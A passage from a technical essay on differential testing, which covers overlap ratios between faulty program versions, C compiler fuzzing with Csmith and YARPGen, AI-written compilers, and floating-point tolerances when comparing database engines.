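In the worst case, *b* = 0. The other program's fault never shows up alone, so the tester cannot find and repair it first. Only the visible failures of A can reveal A, and the factor is

1 / (1 − *r*).

The last column of the table shows the worst case for a fault that causes one failure per million inputs. With a perfect oracle, about 3 million random tests would give a 95% chance of finding it.

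| Overlap ratio *r* | Delay factor, equally frequent faults | Delay factor, worst case | Tests for a 95% chance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 4 million |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 million |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 | 30 million |
| 0.98 | 25.5 | 50 | 150 million |

Even when comparison with the other program misses half of a fault's failures, the tester needs at most twice as many tests, which is often practical. Brilliant and Knight conclude that comparison is almost as good as a perfect oracle unless the overlap ratio is very close to 1.

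They had not yet measured how often such high ratios occur, but the 2026 experiment gives some reason for concern. If the 16 agent programs that apparently failed on the same inputs also gave the same wrong outputs, any two of them would have an overlap ratio of 1. Neither would fail separately, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the fault in either.

Comparison also tends to leave behind the worst faults, those that make versions fail identically. Saglietti and Ehrenberger estimated the reliability of compared programs by assuming that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. Brilliant and Knight accept this assumption for the start of testing but point out that it becomes less likely to hold as testing continues, because disagreements lead to repairs and identical failures do not. After a test of every possible input, any remaining failures would be identical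 ones.

### The collinear-points fault

A pair of faults in the 1986 programs shows both a short delay in detection and a complete failure to detect. Each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these values.

The omission had different effects because the students' algorithms differed in other ways. According to Knight and Leveson, it caused 231 failures per million inputs in one program and only 37 in another. Whenever the second program failed because of it, the first did too.

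Knight and Leveson do not report whether the two programs gave the same wrong outputs on those 37 inputs. If the outputs were the same, and we ignore the programs' other faults, the second program's fault has an overlap ratio of 1, because the first program gives the same wrong output every time that fault causes a failure. The first program's fault has a ratio of only 37/231, or 0.16. The overlap ratio for a pair of programs can therefore differ greatly depending on which fault the tester is looking for.

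A perfect oracle would find the rarer fault after 1,000,000/37 ≈ 27,027 tests on average. With comparison, the tester must first find the other fault, which shows up alone on 231 − 37 = 194 inputs per million. The average total is

1,000,000/194 + 1,000,000/37 ≈ 5,155 + 27,027 = 32,182 tests.

This is only 19% more than with a perfect oracle, even though the first program initially hides every failure of the second. The delay is short because the first program fails often on its own, and repairing it exposes the other fault.

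A repair removes the hidden failures only if it covers the whole fault. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) consider a pessimistic case in which all joint failures are identical. They conclude that comparing the programs would improve each one separately but would not reduce the number of inputs on which both fail. That follows only if the repairs leave the joint failures untouched. A programmer who adds the missing angle to the first program after seeing one of the 194 visible failures also corrects its output on the 37 hidden ones, which would not happen if the programmer patched only the inputs on which failures were seen.

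### When nobody repairs the reference

An automatic grader usually has a fixed reference and treats every difference as the candidate's mistake. Brilliant and Knight did not analyse this arrangement, but their model implies that the intermediate state disappears, because nobody repairs the reference, and that a failure of the candidate can show only on the inputs counted in *a* and *d*. The delay factor is then always 1/(1 − *r*), which was the worst case for two programs under repair, however often the reference fails alone.

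Suppose the program with 231 failures per million becomes the reference. The table shows how three candidates would fare on a million inputs, under the same assumptions as before.

| Candidate | Inputs on which it is wrong | Inputs on which the grader marks it wrong | Wrong outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0 | 231 | 0 |
| Program with the rarer fault | 37 | 194 | 37 |
| Program with exactly the reference's fault | 231 | 0 | 231 |

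The grader ranks the candidates in exactly the wrong order. It rejects 194 of the second program's correct outputs and accepts all 37 of its incorrect ones. A developer who changed that program until it matched the reference would raise its failures from 37 to 231 per million.

Running more random tests would not help. A test catches a real failure of the candidate with probability (1 − *r*)*p*, so the chance of catching at least one in *n* tests is

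1 − (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)^*n*.

With *r* = 1, this is zero for every *n*. A hundred million tests would produce about 19,400 differences, all on inputs that the second program handles correctly, and about 3,700 matches in which both outputs are wrong. A better generator would not help either, because this candidate has no failing input on which the reference gives a different output. But someone who worked through even one of the differences by hand could discover that the reference was at fault.

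### Comparing more than two programs

When there are several comparison programs, Brilliant and Knight count a failure as hidden only if every one of them gives the same wrong output as the candidate. Adding one correct program to the two above would therefore reduce both overlap ratios to zero, because the programs' outputs would then differ on all 231 failing inputs.

However, the tester has to investigate those differences. If a majority vote decides the output instead, the two faulty programs outvote the correct one on the 37 inputs where they give the same wrong output.

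Bishop suggests that this helps explain why comparison found 31 of 33 faults in a repeat of PODS, a project in which three teams each wrote a reactor protection program, but only 123 of 270 in another study. The PODS testers analysed all three programs whenever their results differed and retested after each repair, while the other study counted a fault as found only if a correct majority outvoted it. The PODS tests also exposed a fault shared by the project's supposedly perfect programs, which Bishop traces to an incorrect acceptance test.

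### Inputs of unequal difficulty

Brilliant and Knight take the overlap between two faults as given. An earlier model, from Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), gives a general formula for the effect of hard inputs, which make separately written programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee consider all the programs that a population of programmers might write for a task. They define the difficulty of an input *x*, θ(*x*), as the share of those programs that fail on it.

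Now draw two programs separately from this population. On a particular input, both fail with probability θ(*x*)², as independence would suggest. But the tester does not know in advance which input will come up, so the overall probability is the average of θ² across all inputs. By the definition of variance,

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability of a joint failure if failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more frequent, on average, than they would be if failures were independent.

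Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins, but the numbers work equally well for programs. Suppose 40% of programs fail on half of the inputs and 60% fail on the other half. An average program fails half the time, so independence predicts joint failures on 25% of inputs. The actual figure is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

The excess is small because the difficulties are similar. It is far larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the difficulty of the rest ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

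When one program in the example fails, the other fails on the same input with probability 0.37/0.58, or 64%. If their wrong outputs also match, comparison misses nearly two thirds of those failures. If the programs failed independently, it would miss fewer than one in a hundred. So even when two programs both have low failure rates, a tester cannot infer that one will usually be correct when the other fails.

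The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that programmers might write. A particular pair may have no failing inputs in common, and Eckhardt and Lee note that this would not contradict the theorem, just as two heads in a row do not prove that a coin is biased.

In the model, adding more programs to a vote makes a correct majority more likely on inputs where less than half the population fails, but makes a wrong result more likely where more than half fails, at least when the wrong outputs agree. Eckhardt and Lee count any majority of failures as a system failure, whether or not the outputs match.

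Testing can increase the correlation between programs' failures. Popov and Littlewood show that if programmers debug two programs on the same set of tests, the programs tend to keep the same faults. Suppose half of all possible test sets would remove every failure on a given input, while the other half would leave 20% of programs failing on it. If each program gets its own randomly chosen test set, each has a 10% chance of failing on that input afterwards, and both fail with probability 0.1² = 1%. If they share a test set, both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.2² = 2%. A reference and a candidate that have passed the same tests are therefore weaker checks on each other than two programs that have passed different ones. The drawback of separate test sets is that each program goes through only part of the available tests.

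### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the programmers to use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. An input can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the probability that both programs fail is

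average of θ_Aθ_B = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are unusually hard for one method tend to be unusually hard for the other. It can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Using different methods can help even without reaching that point. Suppose 98% of inputs are easy for everyone, and two awkward kinds make up 1% each. Programs written with method A fail on 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second. For method B, the figures are reversed. Programs written with either method then fail on an average of 0.4% of all inputs.

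Two programs written with method A fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.3² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.001,

while one of each fails with probability

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006.

Mixing the methods removes 40% of the joint failures, but the mixed pair still fails together almost 40 times as often as it would if the failures were independent (0.004² = 0.000016). This is because the same 98% of inputs are easy for both methods. Even on the easier kind of awkward input for method B, it fails 10% of the time, far above its average of 0.4%.

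The covariance is negative only if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. This would happen in the earlier example if the difficulties of 0.4 and 0.6 were swapped for method B. The two programs would then fail together on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of inputs, slightly below the 25% expected if they failed independently.

Bishop describes real examples from PODS, in which pairs of faults affected a value that could only be 0 or 1. One program always gave 1 when it failed, and the other always gave 0. Since only one of these values can be wrong for a given input, the two faults never caused a joint failure, and comparing the outputs would reveal every failure caused by either fault.

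Arranging this in advance is much harder. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the data of the 1986 experiment. The pair found a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one" and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

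The most different method is not always the best choice, because if method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two programs written with A. Brilliant and colleagues concluded from the faults in the student programs that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

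## C compilers: random programs, undefined behaviour and majority votes

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into machine code. Most compilers also optimise the program, rewriting it to run faster. A mistake in either step may cause a *miscompilation*, in which the compiler reports no error but the finished program does the wrong thing.

Many teams have written compilers for the same C standard, so testers have plenty to compare. Random tests have exposed hundreds of bugs in just the two best-known open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM (whose C compiler is Clang). Unlike the Launch Interceptor experiments, these tests also suggest that separately written programs can fail almost independently, though this evidence has a gap.

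### Why no compiler serves as the reference

GCC might seem trustworthy enough to be the reference, since so much software depends on it. But Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, report that every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. They spent three years testing 11 compilers with Csmith, their generator of random C programs. The version of GCC that came with one release of the Ubuntu operating system got this function wrong:

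```c
int foo(void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0, because 1 is not greater than 255, but the compiled version returned 1.

The compiler gave the same wrong answer at every optimisation level, so a tester who treated the unoptimised result as correct would have missed the bug. Yang and colleagues found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation off.

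CompCert comes closest to a trustworthy reference, because its developers have mathematically proved that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. But version 1.6 miscompiled the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code treated it as false. This bug and five others were in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover.

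Yang and colleagues therefore compared the compilers with each other. Each Csmith program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs each executable and compares the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority's, the tester suspects that compiler first, much as McKeeman had proposed.

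Testers can also compare different optimisation levels of one compiler with little extra effort. In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with 21 versions of GCC and LLVM at five levels each, or 105 compilations per program. The versions and levels of one compiler share much of their code, so these would not be 105 independent votes. A vote among the five levels would have missed the Ubuntu bug, for instance, because all five gave the same wrong result.

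### Programs with more than one correct output

Different checksums prove that a compiler has a bug only if the program has exactly one correct output. Many C programs don't. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of *undefined behaviour*, such as letting a signed integer overflow. If a program does one of these things, the standard places no requirement at all on the result. Take these two lines:

```c
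int x = INT_MAX;               /* the largest possible int */
printf("%d\n", (x + 1) > x);
```

Suppose a C program prints `(x+1)>x` when `x` is `INT_MAX`, the largest `int`. One compiler may add 1 to `x`, which on most machines wraps round to the most negative integer, and print 0. Another may simplify the comparison to "true", because `x+1` is greater than `x` whenever the sum does not overflow, and print 1. Both compilers are correct, because C leaves signed overflow undefined. Yang and colleagues note that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all evaluated `(x+1)>x` as 1 while also evaluating `INT_MAX+1` as the most negative integer.

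The standard also lists 52 kinds of *unspecified behaviour*, where the compiler may choose between several options and need not choose consistently. One is the order in which it evaluates the arguments of a function:

```c
int n = 0;
int next(void) { n = n + 1; return n; }
int subtract(int a, int b) { return a - b; }
/* in main: */
printf("%d\n", subtract(next(), next()));
```

If the compiler evaluates the left argument first, the program computes 1 − 2 and prints −1. If it starts with the right argument, the program prints 1.

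A majority vote cannot settle such cases, because it shows only which choice is more common. McKeeman had already recognised the problem, but his generators avoided only some undefined behaviour, and only while shrinking a failing program.

### How Csmith and YARPGen avoid ambiguity

Csmith avoids ambiguity as it generates each program. Instead of `a + b`, it writes a call to a wrapper function that checks whether the sum would overflow and, if so, returns a safe value. It keeps array indexes in range by taking the remainder after division by the array's length. It also tracks which variables each expression reads and writes. If it has written `p + func()` and `func` might change `p`, it discards the call and tries something else.

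Loops are harder, because code that is safe on the first pass may be unsafe on the second. For example, a loop may store a number through a pointer and later set that pointer to null, so the store would be undefined on the second pass. Csmith checks the whole loop once it is complete and deletes code from the end until the program is safe.

Some ambiguity remains because the standard lets each compiler choose the size of an `int`, as long as it documents the choice. Yang and colleagues saw no way to write realistic C programs that do not depend on such choices, so they compare only compilers that made the same choices.

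Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, argue that the wrappers hide patterns an optimiser would rewrite, so the optimiser is tested less thoroughly. Their generator, YARPGen, needs no wrappers. Its main version writes programs without loops and works out the value of every variable as it goes. When an operation would be undefined, YARPGen replaces it with a similar one that is safe for those values. For instance, if `a + b` would overflow, it writes `a - b`. The team checked these replacements on every possible 4-bit value and proved some of them correct at full width.

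YARPGen also has "generation policies", which make its programs more varied. One fills part of a program with bitwise operations, and another reuses earlier expressions so that the optimiser has duplicates to remove. With these policies, the optimisations that YARPGen targets occurred 20% more often on average in LLVM and 40% more often in GCC.

### What the campaigns found

Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. In two years, YARPGen found 83 in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler. The table divides the bugs into compiler crashes and wrong code, and omits the bugs Csmith found in other compilers.

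| Generator | Compiler | Crashes | Wrong code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | GCC | 50 | 29 | 79 |
| Csmith | LLVM | 136 | 66 | 202 |
| YARPGen | GCC | 32 | 51 | 83 |
| YARPGen | LLVM | 53 | 9 | 62 |
| YARPGen | Intel | 30 | 46 | 76 |

A tester can notice a crash without a second compiler, so comparison was needed only for the wrong-code bugs, which make up about a third of the Csmith bugs in the table and half of the YARPGen bugs. Wrong-code bugs are more dangerous than crashes, though, because the programmer gets no warning of them.

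The bugs also mattered to people who write ordinary programs. GCC's developers gave 25 of the Csmith bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. Application developers independently reported about 10% of the LLVM bugs that YARPGen found.

By 2011, the newest version of GCC in the million-program experiment miscompiled about 54 programs per million, and the newest LLVM about 2. These low rates apply only to the kind of program that Csmith generates, and the developers had been fixing the bugs it exposed. Yang (2014), in *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers*, reports that Csmith had by then found over 450 bugs in GCC and LLVM. Eventually it found very few new ones, but other methods, including YARPGen, still found many. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, rebuilt YARPGen to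 generate loops and found another 122 bugs. The strict rules against undefined behaviour may also hide bugs, so Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson tried relaxing them in *CsmithEdge*.

### Do compilers share wrong answers?

Yang and colleagues knew about Knight and Leveson's results, but they found no sign of correlated failures among unrelated compilers. They never saw a majority of compilers give the same wrong output, or even two unrelated compilers do so. Livinskii and colleagues describe such matches as very rare.

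Whether the testers would have noticed a shared mistake depends on how many compilers made it. If two of three unrelated compilers make the same mistake, they outvote the third, and the tester first suspects the correct compiler. But compiler developers ignore bug reports based on huge random programs, so the tester has to reduce the program to a few lines and check by hand what it should print. This check would reveal that the majority was wrong. The absence of such cases in three years of testing is therefore evidence that they are rare.

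Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they would not detect a mistake that all the compilers shared. They consider such a mistake unlikely because they have never seen even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

That inference is reasonable for most of the bugs Csmith finds. Yang and colleagues point out that these are in the *middle end*, the part of a compiler that optimises the program. Each compiler first translates the program into its own internal form, so the developers of different optimisers are solving rather different problems. In the Launch Interceptor experiments, all the programmers had to work out the same geometry.

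The inference is weaker for misreadings of the C standard, which could affect every compiler in the same way. Yang and colleagues admit that Csmith is poor at finding these, and the 2011 version did not generate strings, recursion or floating-point numbers. One example is the remainder when the most negative integer is divided by −1. Mathematically it is 0, and the 1999 standard did not explicitly call the operation undefined, but most compilers treated it as undefined. Yang and colleagues followed the compilers and made Csmith's programs avoid the operation, so their tests could not have exposed this behaviour, whether it was a shared fault or a gap in the standard.

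To find a mistake that all the compilers share, a tester needs an expected result that doesn't come from any of them. YARPGen could provide one, because it tracks the value of every variable and can compute the correct checksum. Livinskii and colleagues compared compilers instead, because they would have had to update the expected checksum each time they simplified a failing program.

*Csmith testing* (Cuoq, 2012) describes another possible source of reference output, the program analyser Frama-C. Its developers modified it to calculate the exact checksum of a Csmith program without compiling it, then compared it with the compiled program's output. They wanted to find bugs in Frama-C, and found many, but the same comparison could also expose compiler bugs.

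CompCert provides some indirect evidence too. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing its 2011 development version and found no wrong code. If the other compilers in those tests had all shared an optimiser bug, CompCert's output would probably have differed from theirs, because the proof covers its own optimiser.

### Two settings of one compiler

Often a language has only one serious compiler. The tester can then compile each program twice with different settings, but any part of the compiler that both settings use can produce the same mistake in both outputs.

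The number of bugs found depends heavily on which settings are compared. *RVISmith* (2025) tests how compilers handle the vector instructions of RISC-V processors, which work on many numbers at once. Comparing different compilers and optimisation levels detected all of its new bugs. Compiling two equivalent programs with the same compiler and settings detected only four, all of them crashes.

In *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler*, Shastry (2026) had to compare the compiler's output under different settings. Solidity is the main language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, where a faulty program may handle money and nobody can edit it afterwards. Shastry's tool, SolSmith, generates Solidity programs and compiles each one in two ways. It compares optimised with unoptimised code to test the optimiser, and output from the compiler's old and new code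 generators to test the translation.

In more than three years, SolSmith found 25 miscompilation bugs, 17 of them in the optimisers. One optimisation rule replaced *x* × 2^*y* with a shift of *x* by *y* binary places. The two are mathematically equal, and the developers had checked the rule with an automatic prover. But the replacement also swapped the order in which the program calculated *x* and *y*. In Shastry's example, calculating *x* writes the value 2 to storage, and calculating *y* reads it back. The original code gives 2 × 2² = 8. The optimised code reads the empty storage first, so it gives 2 × 2⁰ = 2. The comparison revealed this mistake, which the proof had missed because it did not cover such side effects.

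Both code generators use the same *front end*, which reads the source code and checks its types. If the front end misinterprets a program, both outputs will be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Shastry accepts this limitation because the test needs no human to supply the answers.

Only one of the 25 miscompilation bugs is listed under the front end, but this does not show that the front end is reliable. SolSmith also caused 164 crashes, which it can detect without comparing anything, and close to half were in two front-end components, the type checker and a built-in verification tool. Crashes and miscompilations are different failures, so these counts can't be used to estimate how many front-end miscompilations SolSmith missed. They do suggest that the front-end miscompilation count is low partly because of the method.

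Other shared parts can hide bugs too. In the Solidity compiler, the file with the most miscompilation bugs is a list of algebraic rules that both optimisers use. If a tester compared the two code generators with both optimisers switched on, a wrong rule could affect both outputs. Comparing with unoptimised code avoids this problem, but it would not have caught the Ubuntu bug, which appeared at every optimisation level and only showed up when compared with a different compiler.

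### Sorting real bugs from noise

Even programs without undefined behaviour can produce misleading results. About 10% of Csmith's programs apparently never finish, so the tester has to stop them after a fixed time. In the million-program experiment, Yang and colleagues counted a test only if every compiled version finished within five seconds. This rule removes endless programs, but it also discards any test in which a compiler bug made a program run forever when it should have finished.

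SolSmith uses Ethereum's own limit. Every operation uses some "gas", and a program stops when it reaches its gas limit. Shastry reports that running out of gas looks the same in both runs, so it causes no false alarms. However, optimised code uses less gas, so a program close to the limit could in principle finish in one run and not in the other. SolSmith also has to ignore instructions that return the remaining gas or the size of the code, since these values should differ between the two versions.

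JavaScript engines, which run code in web browsers, produce far more noise. If a program asks for the text of certain functions, Apple's engine includes the function's name, while Google's and Mozilla's leave it out. The language standard allows both. In *SmartOracle*, Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim (2026) ran four engines against each other for 48 hours and collected about 10,000 differences. They grouped similar ones, but a novice could still need more than half an hour to judge a single group.

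Their tool, SmartOracle, divides this work among AI agents. One isolates the difference and writes a short program that reproduces it, while another looks up the relevant passage in the language standard. The agents can run code on any of the engines to test an explanation. A critic agent then looks for reasons to think the difference is harmless, and a coordinating agent decides whether to report it.

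SmartOracle recognised 84% of the 44 known bugs in one collection, 75% of 16 in another and 73% of 238 that the team had labelled itself. It also wrongly reported 24 of 136 harmless differences, or 18%. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, harmless differences can outnumber real bugs by more than 100 to 1. At 100 to 1, SmartOracle would report about 18 harmless differences for each real bug, so only about one report in twenty would be a real bug. It is still a useful filter, because it removes more than four fifths of the harmless differences for about $0.003 per case. Its agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

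SmartOracle led to eight new bug reports on current engines. Developers confirmed four and fixed one. The team gave the agents only cases in which at least one engine differed from the others, although the agents could also have checked unanimous answers against the standard.

### Compilers written by AI agents

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, an account of a C compiler written entirely by AI. He reports that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

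When compiling the kernel, all 16 agents at first ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC as a "known-good compiler oracle". A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. This let each agent look for bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

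GCC supplies parts that are presumably correct, and the test checks only whether the kernel runs, whereas a typical differential test would compare the two compilers' outputs. Mixing the compilers can also reveal errors that Claude's compiler makes consistently. If it stored some kind of data in the wrong order, the files it compiled could exchange that data with each other without trouble, but they would clash with files that GCC had compiled.

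Random programs soon revealed more bugs. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, cites early results in which the compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong. Regehr, who helped create both generators, then reduced each failure he found to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix it with GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each generator produced no further miscompilation, so the failure rate for each kind of program is below about 15 per million, with 95% confidence. Codex made only one serious mistake, when the reduced program contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct output.

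Regehr found that most of the bugs were the kind a programmer would make by not reading the C standard closely. For example, one part of the compiler assumed that many unsigned 32-bit numbers would fit into a signed 32-bit integer, although the larger ones don't. Bugs in established compilers are mostly deep in the optimiser, where each compiler works differently. Compilers seem more likely to share misreadings of the standard than optimiser bugs, so the reassuring results from GCC and LLVM may not apply to several compilers written by AI.

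Such a compiler may not be very independent of GCC either. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Regehr points out that language models learn from the code of many C compilers. In a review for the software company Modular, LLVM's co-creator Chris Lattner wrote that the design documents for Claude's compiler show detailed knowledge of existing compilers. Lattner did not object to this, since he had learned from GCC while building Clang. For a tester, though, this knowledge makes agreement between Claude's compiler and GCC weaker evidence of correctness, and the bugs that Regehr found cannot show how many faults the two compilers share.

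*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) goes further by removing the outside compiler. Martin Monperrus, who also worked on the 2026 Launch Interceptor study, had a Claude agent write a small operating system and the compiler, assembler and linker needed to build it. While GCC and other existing tools were still part of the build, the agent used them as references. For example, it checked that its linker produced the same bytes as an existing tool.

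The compiler then had to reproduce itself. GCC compiled its source code, the resulting program compiled the same source code again, and the program from that step compiled it a third time. The second and third versions had to be identical, byte for byte. A match shows that the compiler's output no longer depends on GCC, but not that it is correct, since a wrong rule in the source code can produce the same mistake in both versions. Monperrus therefore relied on a separate test that started the whole operating system and compared its text output with the expected text. That test caught the compiler reading the code for a backspace as the letter *b*, so typing "build" produced "uild".

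The project's record lists 113 defects in the system itself, 45 of which caused no error message, and another 12 in the oracles. One test never ran because nobody had entered its expected result. In another case, commands printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed.

A pointer test passed even though the assembler was mishandling a multiplication used to find positions in an array, because the code that wrote the array and the code that read it used the same wrong formula. For example, if such a fault puts item 3 of an array where item 5 should be, a program that stores 40 in item 3 and then reads item 3 still gets 40 back, because it looks in the same wrong place.

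The fault became apparent when a program built with the agent's tools had to read its command-line arguments and could not open its input file. The Linux kernel had written those arguments to the right place in memory. The agent fixed the multiplication but never strengthened the test.

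## Database engines: how far two correct floating-point answers may differ

The 2011 version of Csmith left out floating-point numbers, so its users did not have to decide whether a small numerical difference was a bug. That decision is harder to avoid when testing database engines, the programs that store tables and answer queries, which are usually written in SQL. Many queries compute a total, a variance or another *aggregate* of a column of numbers. Testers can load the same table into PostgreSQL, MySQL and DuckDB and compare the answers, but two engines can both add up a column correctly and return different totals.

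### Three numbers with two correct sums

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. Müller, Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs*, show the effect with a toy format that keeps three binary digits and cuts off the rest. Between 2 and 4, it can store only multiples of 0.5, and between 4 and 8 only whole numbers. Take 1.25, 1.25 and 3.5, whose true sum is 6:

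(1.25 + 1.25) + 3.5 = 2.5 + 3.5 = 6

1.25 + (1.25 + 3.5) = 1.25 + 4 = 5

In the second line, the computer cuts 4.75 to 4 and then 5.25 to 5. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, meaning the grouping of the numbers can change the result.

Engines mostly use double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can be as large as the answer itself. Near 10^16, neighbouring doubles are 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16. An engine that adds 10^16, 1 and −10^16 from left to right therefore returns 0, while one that adds the two large numbers first returns 1.

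A SUM query doesn't specify the order in which the engine adds the rows. Müller and colleagues summed three numbers in PostgreSQL, updated an unrelated column and ran the same query again. The total changed because PostgreSQL had stored the updated row as a new record in a different place. Parallel execution can also change the total. In *Non-deterministic behavior with floating point in parallel mode*, a message to PostgreSQL's developers, Ruben Buchatskiy reported a total of 448157055361.319 from one process, and totals ending in .341 and .348 from two parallel runs. The developer Tom Lane replied that parallelism was not especially to blame, since any change in row order could have the same effect. Teradata's *Aggregate Operations on Floating Point Data* describes an engine that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

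The order of the output rows can also differ legitimately. Unless a query asks for sorted results, DuckDB may return A, B on one run and B, A on the next. The comparator can easily handle this by sorting both outputs first. *Understanding and Reusing Test Suites Across Database Systems* (Zhong and Rigger, 2024) describes an option for this in SQLite's test suite, called "rowsort". If the query does ask for sorted results, the comparator shouldn't sort the outputs, because that would hide an engine that sorts them wrongly.

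### Why no fixed tolerance works

Testers usually deal with rounding by allowing a small difference. An *absolute tolerance* is a fixed amount, such as 0.01. A tolerance of 0.01 would reject Buchatskiy's totals, which differ by up to 0.029 in 448 billion, yet accept an answer thousands of times too large if the right one is a millionth. A *relative tolerance* is a fixed fraction of the reference's output, so it adapts to large and small numbers but allows no difference when the reference returns 0. For example, the standard deviation of a column that contains only the value 3.7 should be 0, but DuckDB may return a number slightly above 0 when it uses several threads.

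Many comparators therefore add the two. The function `isclose` in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, accepts an output *a* for a reference output *b* if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*b*|.

Graders of AI-written GPU code use the same kind of rule. The rule is not symmetric, because the tolerance depends on the size of the reference but not of the output. With rtol = 0.1 and atol = 0, an output of 90 passes against a reference of 100, but an output of 100 fails against a reference of 90. By default, rtol is 0.00001 and atol is 0.00000001. NumPy's developers warn that this atol doesn't suit numbers much smaller than one. For example, if the right answer is a billionth, the rule accepts an answer ten times too large.

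Changing the two settings does not solve the problem, because the possible rounding error depends on the data. Two correct engines may return 0 and 1 for the three numbers above, and any sensible tolerance would reject one of them. But if a faulty engine skips one row when summing a column of 10,000 equal prices, its total is 0.01% too low, far more than rounding could explain. According to Zhong and Rigger, DuckDB's own test runner accepts floating-point results within 1%, so an engine could skip 99 of these rows and still pass.

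### A tolerance computed from the data

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Bounded, Indeterminate, or a Bug*, calculate the allowed error separately for each column. They compute the reference result without rounding, which is possible because every double is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, and a program can add such fractions exactly. The fractions represent the stored numbers, which may differ from the numbers somebody typed. For example, a computer stores 0.1 as a double slightly larger than 0.1, but that difference is not an error in the engine's summation.

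The next step is to work out how much rounding could have changed the engine's answer. This depends on the *condition number*, the factor by which a calculation magnifies small relative errors. For a function *f* of one variable, it is |*x f*′(*x*)/*f*(*x*)|. For a sum, it is

κ = (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|) / |*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ|.

κ is 1 if all the numbers have the same sign, and large if positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, because small errors in large numbers are then big compared with the total.

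One addition of doubles has a relative rounding error of at most *u* = 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. When an engine adds *n* numbers one after another, each number passes through at most *n* − 1 additions, so rounding can change its contribution by a fraction of about *nu* at most. The precise factor is γₙ = *nu*/(1 − *nu*). The total error is therefore at most γₙ times the sum of the absolute values, and dividing by the true total gives

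relative error ≤ γₙκ.

This bound holds for any row order. For the 10,000 prices, κ = 1 and the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻¹². Skipping one row causes an error about 90 million times larger than that, so rounding can't explain it. For the three numbers 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶, κ is about 2 × 10¹⁶ and the bound is 6.7, or 670%, so rounding can explain an answer of 0 instead of 1, which is an error of 100%.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then give each answer one of four verdicts.

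| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | The answer equals the exact value |
| Indeterminate | The answer is not exact, and the bound is 1 or more |
| Bounded | The bound is below 1, and the error is within it |
| Anomaly | The bound is below 1, and the error exceeds it |

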